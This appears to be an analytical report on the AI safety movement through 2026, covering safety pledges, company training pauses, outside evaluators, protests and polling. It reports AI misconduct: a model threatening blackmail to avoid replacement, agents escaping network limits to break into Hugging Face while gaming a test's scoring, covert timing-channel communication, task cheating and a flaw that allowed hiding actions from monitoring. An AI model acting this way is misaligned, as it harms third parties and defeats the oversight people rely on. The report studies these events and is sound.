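Most of the companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework did so. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. These included ten of the sixteen original signatories, though xAI's framework was only a draft. The other two were Magic and Nvidia. Mistral and Zhipu were among the original signatories that had not published one.

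The frameworks' effect on what companies did is harder to judge. Experts convened by Governor Newsom wrote in a draft that spring that "only time will bear out" whether companies would match their public declarations with real accountability (quoted in Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report*).

One of Anthropic's promises had already lapsed. In 2023 the company had sorted models into levels of danger and said it would define level 4, including the early warning signs its testers should look for, before it reached level 3. When Claude Opus 4 became its first model to get level-3 protections, the policy set out only broad thresholds for level 4. When Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but not in the main list of revisions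 on its website.

System cards were a mixed success too. Today Headline's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, a reprint of a Fortune newsletter from May 2025, praised Anthropic's 120-page card for Claude Opus 4. The card described a test set in a fictional company, in which the model frequently threatened to expose an engineer's affair rather than accept being replaced. Anthropic received so much criticism for this that the newsletter's writer feared other companies would disclose less. OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and one expert called the card "meager". Neither company had to withdraw its model, and publishing a card late or not at all had little consequence for them.

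### What happened when promises became expensive

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It gave them four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised them 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team later told Fortune that it had never received the promised share.

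Superalignment had famous leaders, staff and a publicly announced budget, but apparently could not make the company deliver the promised computing power. The team's lack of authority and the resignations in protest that followed are signs of co-optation. They don't suggest that the researchers had lost interest, since Leike joined Anthropic the same month to do similar work.

Anthropic's reversal was more explicit. In February 2026, the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping would not have helped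 anyone while competitors were racing ahead.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He also wrote that the company had broken promises on which people had based important decisions. He thought three parts of the plan mattered most:

- regular reports on the overall risk from its models, every three to six months
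- a published roadmap of future safety work
- points at which the chief executive, the board and others could veto a big advance in capability

Anthropic also has separate lists of what it will do on its own and what it thinks every developer should have to do. Mowshowitz objected that if safety requires the second, longer list, then a company that does less is, by its own account, not being safe enough.

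Anthropic's argument is reasonable, and it resembles the employees' argument in "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for a way to slow everybody down together. But the competition was no surprise. Anthropic had rivals in 2023, when it made the pledge, and in 2024, when it promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. The Seoul text made no exception for a company whose rivals were catching up. A pledge to stop is only worth something if it holds when stopping is expensive, so dropping it for that reason is the clearest case of co-optation among these practices. (The reports that partly replaced it are a real gain in disclosure. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of them, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 edition revealed a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that the company did not have to publish.)

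### The pauses of 2026

In August 2026, six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, OpenAI paused some of its training, though it had never made an equivalent pledge. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it announced a two-week halt to the training that prepares its latest models for release. *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*, in the Russian magazine Profile, reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued so that staff could test new safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August.

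OpenAI estimated that monitoring its most capable models took extra computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what those models used. It had promised Superalignment the same percentage, though of a different total. The company apparently found it easier to provide computing power for monitoring models that had already done damage than for research on a danger still years away.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. The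 Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes an experiment in which agents in separate environments exchanged information by measuring small timing differences in a processor's memory.

OpenAI has resumed training its most advanced models, but under a stricter rule than before. The models now train without internet access and practise on stored copies of web pages. OpenAI called this "the responsible approach" given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

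Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised. This is the best example of the last stage of absorption, because the company held back a planned product over a test result. But a company can still use a model internally after shelving its public release, and OpenAI's agents had caused the summer's incidents during internal work.

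OpenAI had reasons to pause that had little to do with the safety movement. By late October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any company in that position would worry about lawsuits and customers. Still, the movement had spent years arguing that developers might have to stop training a model because of how it behaved, and OpenAI did so twice in two months. Both pauses were far shorter than the six-month pause requested in 2023, and OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough.

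In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that companies coordinate with one another, and that governments cooperate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Donald Trump disagreed with it.

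The essay is consistent with the February policy, because in both Anthropic treated slowing down as something for the whole industry to do. The company committed itself only to the first step, which it could take alone. Its six-week delay of a new model in November went further than either document required.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR's work shows how outside evaluation has expanded. In the summer of 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5 before release. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and instead found many cases of cheating on tasks. OpenAI also filled in a checklist meant to show that the results were not misleading. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) then set out a plan to assess each company as a whole, because looking at one model at a time can miss risks from how a company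 uses its models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the first such exercise, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that METR may publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions for material such as customer data and some details of model design. American law does not yet require this much access, but Anthropic can withdraw it, and METR cannot force a company to fix the problems it finds. In October METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws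 affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

METR published its most important study of a company on 5 November 2026. Four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They drew on interviews with about 15 staff, scores for unreleased models and data on computing power. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

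The evidence available to outsiders rests on an index that combines many capability tests into one number, much as Ren and colleagues did. Since October 2025 Anthropic's models had climbed this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

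The researchers cautioned that the index may exaggerate progress in general because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence, because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study.

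Most of the evidence that METR found most informative is missing from the public version. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the material was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, but it coincides with the company's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material it covers. The narrower terms announced in October might have kept more of the report public.

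Independence is a further problem. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that several have given it access and computing credits. The magazine Mother Jones noted that a co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Under METR's updated rules, a co-author in that position would now have to withdraw. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome the news that its models are improving twice as fast. However, METR concluded that an earlier public risk report by Anthropic had understated the acceleration, and an evaluator under the company's influence would not be expected to publish that. METR's team had not expected a large speedup either, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

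OpenAI published its own study later that autumn. Mother Jones found that the study had richer data and a much more modest conclusion, with the rate of progress on a similar measure increasing only slightly. The two companies may really differ, or the measures may not be comparable enough to tell.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a separate report on where Anthropic stood against the policy, with new safety measures. Under the 2023 pledge, a company without adequate safeguards would have had to stop at that point, but the 2026 policy lets Anthropic's leaders decide to continue.

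## Protest, public opinion and media attention

Protests for a pause in AI development have grown from two people to a few hundred since 2023. Most of that growth came after commentators declared the AI safety movement over in 2024.

### From two protesters to a few hundred

PauseAI began in 2023, when Joep Meindertsma set up a server on the chat platform Discord for people who wanted to halt the development of advanced AI. It asks for a pause under a binding international treaty. By mid-2026 it claimed groups in more than 15 countries and about 200 volunteer applications a month. It had spent less than $600,000 in three years, while Coefficient Giving committed almost 600 times as much to AI safety in August 2026.

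PauseAI gave these figures while appealing for donations, with enough money to last until October, so it had a reason to present them favourably. Paying members are a stricter measure than applications. The French chapter, the first to support itself, had a little over a hundred. (PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders.)

The organiser and one other person attended the British group's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, as Foot reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026). In February 2026 more than 300 people marched from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta, according to the Turkish agency Anadolu in Yeni Şafak. They wanted the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause. PauseAI organised the march with groups that campaign against the harms AI already causes, and called it the largest AI safety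 protest so far.

A second group, Stop the AI Race, has held four protests since March 2026. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) describes a small one during a technology conference in September. The largest took place on 14 November, days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, a report by the French agency AFP, describes protesters marching behind a band and demanding a treaty to ban superintelligence. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, joined a similar rally in Washington. In May, his institute published a draft treaty modelled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

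The widest protest was the National Walkout to Freeze AI on 20 October, organised by a new nonprofit called Irreplaceable. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported rallies across 50 American cities and college campuses. News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) covered the walkout at one campus, SUNY Purchase.

| Date | Place | Crowd | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
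| 2023 | London, Google DeepMind | 2 | A participant, quoted by Foot |
| February 2026 | London, OpenAI to Google and Meta | More than 300 | Anadolu, in Yeni Şafak |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco, Dreamforce conference | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco, OpenAI | About two dozen | KQED |
| 20 October 2026 | SUNY Purchase, New York | Dozens | News 12 |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco, OpenAI | About 150 | AFP, in La Nación |
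| 14 November 2026 | Paris | About 100 | The organiser, quoted by AFP |
| Late November 2026 | London | Hundreds | Anadolu, in Yeni Şafak |

The sixfold growth in turnout in San Francisco over two months may partly reflect scheduling, since the two small rallies were on a Thursday morning and a Tuesday, when most people work, and the larger one was on a Saturday. The London marches are a fairer comparison, because Pause AI UK organized both. Tens of thousands of people had signed up to its campaign in September, according to Foot. Unless the actual turnout was much larger than "hundreds" implies, few of them came to the march in November.

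The number of cities with protests is a poor guide to how many people took part. If each of the 50 walkouts had drawn as many people as the one at OpenAI's office, about 1,200 people would have taken part nationwide. La Nación reported that Stop the AI Race was holding rallies in about 20 cities on 14 November, but Enikos, a Greek news site that used AFP's reporting on the same protest, wrote only that the group had announced them. A student from Berkeley told AFP that the movement might sound like a whisper to people, but that there would be silence if it stopped.

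### Allies with other demands

Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, and Irreplaceable later added four more. Stop the AI Race is among them, but most were founded for other causes. These include the union National Nurses United, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Women's March, and two environmental groups, the Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch.

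Irreplaceable appealed to several fears. It quoted AI researchers who think the technology could kill everyone, and it accused AI companies of destroying jobs, damaging the climate and spying on communities. It compared the walkout to the nuclear freeze rally of June 1982, but that comparison makes the walkout look small, since the rally drew at least 750,000 people.

The protesters mostly talked about more immediate problems. In San Francisco, some held signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reported that the organiser in Denver wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centres. An engineering student in Golden worried about the climate, cheating in exams and programmers' job prospects. Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026) quoted the president of the Massachusetts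 Teachers Association, whose demands began with "educators, not ed-tech".

The concessions that would satisfy these people help show whether they belong to the AI safety movement. If Colorado stopped building data centres, the Denver demonstrators would have won much of what they wanted, but OpenAI could still train the same model in another state. A ban on superintelligence would not remove today's chatbots from Boston's classrooms. This report has so far defined the safety movement as people who want to prevent an AI catastrophe, so most of the walkout's partners are its allies rather than its members.

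The distinction is clearer still in the campaign against AI in schools. Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) describes rallies by parents, students and union members in seven American cities in November. One coalition wants a two-year pause on generative AI in New York City's public schools. The city has already imposed a one-year moratorium for many younger pupils, and Google had just announced that it would switch off its AI tools for schools unless administrators turned them on. These campaigners also use the word "pause" and have achieved more than PauseAI, but none of their demands would delay the training of a model.

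In London, the group Pull the Plug invited climate, anti-racist, trade-union and student blocs to march on 5 December. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for democratic oversight and regulation of AI and does not mention a pause. PauseAI reported that people who came to the February march because of AI's present harms ended the day supporting its demand for a pause. That may be true of those who stayed for the closing discussion, but other people who dislike AI may not support a pause.

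These alliances give the safety movement local branches and experienced organisers, but counting its allies' protesters as its own would exaggerate how many people are protesting about the risk of catastrophe.

### Worry, priority and support for rules

Far more people answer polls than join marches. A poll can measure whether people worry about AI, how important they think it is compared with other issues (its salience), or whether they want governments to regulate it. Commentators often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three.

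The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, so its results can show a trend. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, then stayed almost level at 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. The jump came in the year ChatGPT spread and the pause letter was published, and worry had not subsided two years later. These polls all predate the events of 2026, and the question covers AI in general, so the results do not separate worry about jobs from worry about extinction.

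There is some evidence that the more specific fear of losing control of AI did fade. The Seismic Foundation, which surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries, reported that this concern had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. If that is accurate, those who declared the movement over were partly right about the public, though not about the movement's members. Differences between the surveys may explain some of this steep fall, which also came before September 2026.

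The wording of a question can affect poll results as much as the year in which it is asked. *Effective AI Outreach*, an essay on how to talk to the public about AI, cites an early American survey in which 22 per cent thought that AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years. It also cites a YouGov poll in which 44 per cent thought extinction through AI somewhat or very likely. The second figure is twice the first, although the questions were similar, and the gap is larger than most of the changes that commentators describe as trends.

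In the first of those surveys, 72 per cent also said that they worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. The essay treats this as a puzzle, since people who expect extinction ought to be very worried. But some may think a disaster likely in 50 years and expect to be dead by then, and others may see nothing they can do about it. People can therefore believe in a danger without giving it priority, and politicians respond mainly to what people give priority.

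AI had probably become a higher priority for voters by November 2026, judging by the exit poll described earlier, but the poll's question combined AI with data centres. Opposition to data centres is itself strong. Gallup found in May that seven in ten Americans opposed having one near them.

Support for regulation is broad, but expressing it takes little commitment. In October 2025, 80 per cent of Americans told Gallup that they wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. The question included a trade-off, but it also combined two subjects, so people worried about stolen passwords and people worried about a rogue superintelligence could give the same answer.

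British surveys suggest that many people worry about ordinary problems with AI. King's College London reported that 42 per cent of 2,055 adults questioned in June 2026 deliberately limited their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security concerns. In the latest annual survey by DSIT, the British government's science and technology department, 74 per cent were concerned that information from AI might be wrong. Neither figure measures support for the safety movement, although campaigners could easily present them that way.

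### Which harms make people willing to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a trial in March 2026 to find out which worries about AI lead to action. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read different texts about harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

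Environmental harms scored highest on the researchers' index, at 100, followed by job losses at 58, harm to human relationships at 38 and, in last place, human extinction at 14. The index presumably compares the harms with one another, since the top score is exactly 100, so the result doesn't mean that only 14 per cent of people would act against extinction. More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. Signing a petition is better evidence than a stated intention, although it takes only a few seconds.

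Trippenbach and colleagues, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), had reached a similar result with 1,063 respondents, finding that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children had the greatest power to mobilise people, whereas in the British trial jobs were well behind the environment. The two tests suggest that extinction is a poor subject for winning over an average member of the public, but they are less useful for choosing a better one because their top themes differ.

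The trial's size is a strength. It had more than twice the about 1,600 participants that Social Change Lab had budgeted for in a funding proposal for message tests of this kind. Its timing is more of a problem. The researchers noticed that people expressed more anger about child safety in their written answers during a scandal over users making fake nude images with the chatbot Grok. If the news could change the answers within a week, the low score for extinction in March may not have held in September.

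The surge in September, when tens of thousands of people joined Pause AI UK's campaign after hearing a warning about extinction, is compatible with the trial's result. Tens of thousands is well under 1 per cent of British adults, so a message can leave most people unmoved and still bring a small organisation more supporters than it has ever had. People may also find a warning more persuasive when it comes from someone who has just given up a job than when they read it in a survey.

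### How September 2026 happened

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The agents had got around restrictions on their network access and had also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems.

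METR published an independent investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring system worked. They had cooperated in breaking into another company to do better on a test, not as part of a plan against humanity. Safety researchers had warned for years that AI might pursue its objectives in ways its developers never intended.

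On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation from Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who runs a team at Anthropic that tests the company's alignment methods, backed him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent.

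On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", according to the British magazine Prospect. The next day Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone and that development needed to slow down. Dario Amodei published an essay on pacing the frontier on 12 September, and on 14 September Sam Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI.

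Foot told readers of warnings that humanity had a one-in-ten chance of dying out before the end of the decade. This combined Coxon's deadline, around 2030, with Hubinger's probability, which was for a period ending around 2036. The resulting forecast was more alarming than the one either man had made.

This attention appears to have been due to events rather than organising. Joseph Miller, the director of Pause AI UK, told Foot that his group had grown steadily for three years "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed". He credited Coxon. A campaigner has every reason to claim the credit himself, so Miller's account is fairly strong evidence for events. Pause AI UK had also been giving much the same warning since 2023, so its message can't explain the sudden jump.

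However, the break-in alone was not enough to cause the surge in sign-ups that Miller described, which came nearly eight weeks after Hugging Face's disclosure. The incident probably made Coxon's warning more believable, because people could point to something AI agents had done. But it took an insider to connect a technical failure with human survival, and his resignation, unlike the break-in, was a deliberate public act.

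Organisers were also active before September. In April The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a gathering in Berkeley where video creators who usually covered romance novels, climate change or technology learned how to talk about AI wiping out humankind. The group Irreplaceable launched in August. On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. When the attention came, people already had a bill to support and a group to join. Irreplaceable held its national walkout six weeks after the resignation.

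On this evidence, events explain most of the sudden rise in attention, and earlier organising helps to explain why some of that attention turned into protests. According to Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle, interest should soon fall again. Protests continued into late November, but less than three months is too short to test that prediction.

Counting news stories or internet searches would not settle the question either. News agencies sell the same report to many outlets, so a count would include AFP's account of 150 people protesting in San Francisco twice, because it appeared in both Argentina and Greece. Google Trends, the usual measure of search interest, sets the busiest moment in a chosen period at 100 and scales everything else to it, so one exceptional week can make years of steady growth look flat. Neither measure distinguishes alarm from mockery, and an article attacking "doomers"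 counts as much as an interview with Coxon.

### The accusation of a power grab

The attention also brought the movement new enemies. The Dossier, a partisan American newsletter that sides with the Trump administration on AI, argued that the people warning of doom wanted to become "gatekeepers of the AI future". It accused Amodei and Altman of trying to build a cartel by backing strict rules that small competitors could not afford to follow, which would protect the leading companies. It also said that the outside evaluators Amodei wanted to bring into the companies came from the same social circle. Dustin Moskovitz, the movement's biggest donor, had also been an early investor in Anthropic.

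The Dossier reported that several powerful people had similar doubts. Vice-President JD Vance asked why the largest AI companies were begging for regulation and suggested it might be a "Trojan horse" to protect them. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the warnings "made up". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, criticised the influence of effective altruism. The Dossier added that an army does not win by slowing its own technology and hoping its enemy will do the same.

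Most duties in the state laws passed so far apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so these laws give little support to the reasonable worry about competition. The worry applies more strongly to a general slowdown, because the companies already ahead would keep their lead if every company had to stop at today's level.

Protesters can answer that the slowdown they want differs from the companies' version. A ban on superintelligence would prohibit the product that OpenAI and Anthropic are racing to build. Stop the AI Race held its rally outside OpenAI's headquarters, and Clémence Peyrot, who runs the French pause group, told AFP that companies could not be trusted to guarantee people's safety. Critics who treat Amodei and the protesters as a single campaign miss this disagreement. Their criticism of the small circle of donors and experts is stronger, and some people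 inside the field also acknowledge that weakness.

The Dossier's argument about China is less consistent. It accuses the movement of wanting both a global deal that includes China and "unilateral disarmament". These accusations are consistent only if China would sign a deal and then cheat. That is a serious possibility, which is why any treaty would need a way to verify compliance. But the November protesters were asking for an agreement because they opposed acting alone. One of them, former software engineer Zack M. Davis, told AFP that China would take the lead if the United States alone slowed down.

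### The accusation of hype

Critics on the left think the warnings serve the industry. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found it suspicious that executives began talking about extinction just as opposition to data centres and classroom AI was growing across party lines. She did not claim to know whether they believed what they said, but argued that talk of a distant apocalypse is convenient for people who would rather not discuss the harm their products do now.

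Prospect asked why a junior researcher's posts had drawn so much attention when Nick Bostrom and others had said the same for years. It answered that journalists defer to people who build AI, and that the industry has encouraged a myth of brilliant men creating machines no one else can understand. In this view, warnings of extinction and promises of paradise both advertise the technology's power. The linguist Emily Bender complained that reporters ignored critics from outside the industry or treated them as mere sceptics. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, argued that building rules around "a future fantasy" distracts from governing the technology that exists.

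Prospect also disputes the comparison between minds and machines. It describes "artificial general intelligence" as an arbitrary label for whatever abilities companies can achieve and sell. The philosopher Shannon Vallor warns that people who come to see themselves as faulty machines will look for better machines.

The point about deference is hard to dismiss, and it also applies to Foot's garbled forecast. Working at an AI company teaches a person about its models and safety practices, but gives them no special ability to calculate the odds of extinction. Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate is a personal judgement, and reporters should have presented it as one.

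The criticism of the concept of general intelligence weakens the safety movement's case less. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only to be good at hacking and to pursue a goal in a way their developers had not authorised, neither of which requires consciousness or a human-like mind. Critics would rightly reply that the break-in was still very far from killing everyone, but it was both an existing harm and a loss of control.

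Lennard herself noted that AI shares had fallen during the alarm, which would be an odd result if the warnings were meant as advertising. She suggested that the same people might profit from investment in both AI and AI safety. That could be true of some executives and donors, but it is less plausible for volunteers in a group that has spent under $600,000 in three years.

In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that one fear drives out another. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. Such experiments can't show what happens in a parliament or a newsroom, where time is limited and one subject can displace another. But the campaigns that Lennard thought were at risk remained visible that autumn.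 In October people carried signs about data centres at a protest outside OpenAI, and in November parents in seven cities were still rallying against AI in the classroom.

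## What the movement's own strategists say changed

If the AI safety movement changed its strategy, it should have left dated plans that explain why, written before anyone knew how the new methods would turn out. If the reasons appear only after a defeat, the movement may be describing a failure as a change of strategy. People in the movement discuss their methods at length on blogs and forums, so it is possible to check when they gave their reasons.

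### Persuading leaders through experts

Anton Leicht, a researcher on AI policy, has written the fullest criticism of the movement's original method. His *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (December 2024) argued that ChatGPT had created an opportunity for new policy, but not a large enough one for what safety advocates wanted. They had pushed for binding rules on dangers that mostly did not exist yet, and he argued that such rules would immediately burden companies with paperwork without visibly improving voters' lives. He thought advocates should have concentrated on building up the AI safety institutes, which had met little opposition and could advise governments once the dangers became concrete.

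Two months later, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht called the original method the "2023 playbook". He describes advocates introducing leading experts to politicians who had just discovered AI and knew how little they understood it. The experts explained the technology and warned of its dangers. He credits such meetings with persuading Rishi Sunak to set up the British institute and hold the first summit.

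Leicht thought this had stopped working because politicians now believed they understood AI. The experts also no longer seemed neutral, since anyone could look up which side they had taken on SB 1047. The movement had no other way to put pressure on politicians. Voters told pollsters that they supported safety rules, but did not rank them among their priorities. Republicans associated the cause with Democrats, although Democrats had not adopted it. AI safety also looked too expensive for a quiet deal between the parties.

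He warned against renaming AI safety "AI security" without giving up any demands, because politicians would notice the same people asking for the same things. He also warned against small victories that would later do the movement more harm than good, such as broad state AI laws or alliances with opponents of data centres. The movement's opponents would then blame it for every unpopular clause. *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This*, a reply that dates his article to 17 February 2025, welcomed the article as a sign that people finally saw the need for reframing, although he had argued nearly the opposite.

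Leicht was explaining a defeat after it had happened, so his diagnosis doesn't show that anyone changed strategy in advance. But he gave his advice before the events that tested it, and the results are mixed. The institutes have survived, though the British and American ones lost "safety" from their names. Campaigners ignored his warning about state laws and helped to pass several. The backlash he feared came as an executive order and an expensive election campaign, but by December 2026 Congress had not overridden those laws. He also saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority in 2026, but that November senior Democrats were preparing bills on audits and safety standards.

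Others adapted the inside method. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* recommends work that those governments would want for their own reasons, such as preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. This changes the strategy while keeping safety as the aim. Leicht would presumably ask which demands supporters of this approach had given up.

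### The plan of 2024

Researchers close to the AI companies had a different plan. In April 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong reconstructed it, as it had stood in mid-2024, in the series *Have we already lost?* (2026):

1. Gain time, mainly by getting companies to promise in advance to stop if their models became too dangerous.
2. Build AI that could make research two or three times as productive, and control it well enough to use it safely.
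3. Use that AI's work to solve the technical and political problems of superintelligence.

The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon and that people could not solve the alignment problem in time without AI's help. It also assumed that researchers could describe the problems precisely enough for an AI to work on them. Supporters therefore invested heavily in Anthropic, in tests for dangerous abilities and in alignment methods for existing models. The plan's third step got the least attention, and many people hoped to improvise it.

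The author was writing two years later, and people tend to remember their old plans as tidier than they were. But the first step does appear in documents from the time, including Anthropic's 2023 policy and the Seoul commitments of May 2024. One commenter objected that this was "the Constellation Plan", named after a research centre in Berkeley, and not the whole field's plan. The commenter said Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, had spent much of its effort keeping other plans possible.

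The author gave these reasons for being more pessimistic than in 2024:

- Many policy plans had failed, including the voluntary promises.
- AI was improving at the faster end of what people had expected.
- Some of the more ambitious technical research had not paid off.
- Politics had turned against the cause, both in the United States and internationally.
- The community had gone "all-in" on Anthropic and lost its independence.

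The last point seems exaggerated, given how many independent groups have grown since 2022. It would be more accurate if it covered only the most experienced technical researchers, many of whom work at Anthropic.

*Have we already lost?* still answered no. Its third part argued that some of the bad news was also useful. Fast progress had made the dangers concrete enough to persuade people, as when Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public because it could exploit weaknesses in software. American hostility had made European governments more willing to defy Washington, perhaps over AI too. Other reasons for hope had held since 2024: almost nobody wants to die, American voters distrust the technology companies, and most of the government institutes and company safety teams still exist. Anthropic's models had also caught up with OpenAI's, and improvised alignment methods had kept working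 on more capable models than some people had expected them to.

That last reason weakened in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems. The author had written that models were bad at acting covertly without much prompting, and that nobody had seen one deliberately sabotage a company's work. Anthropic's success is also a doubtful reason for hope. A careful company's lead makes AI safer only if the company uses it to slow down, and Anthropic had just withdrawn its promise to stop.

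In the series, the author openly says that central parts of the 2024 plan failed and then discusses what might replace it.

### Turning to the public

The PauseAI groups had been trying to win over the public since 2023, and by late 2025 the rest of the movement was arguing about whether to join them. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes the older approach as an "inside game" of working inside companies, governments and think tanks. That approach had produced results, but they were fragile, as with the executive order that Trump revoked.

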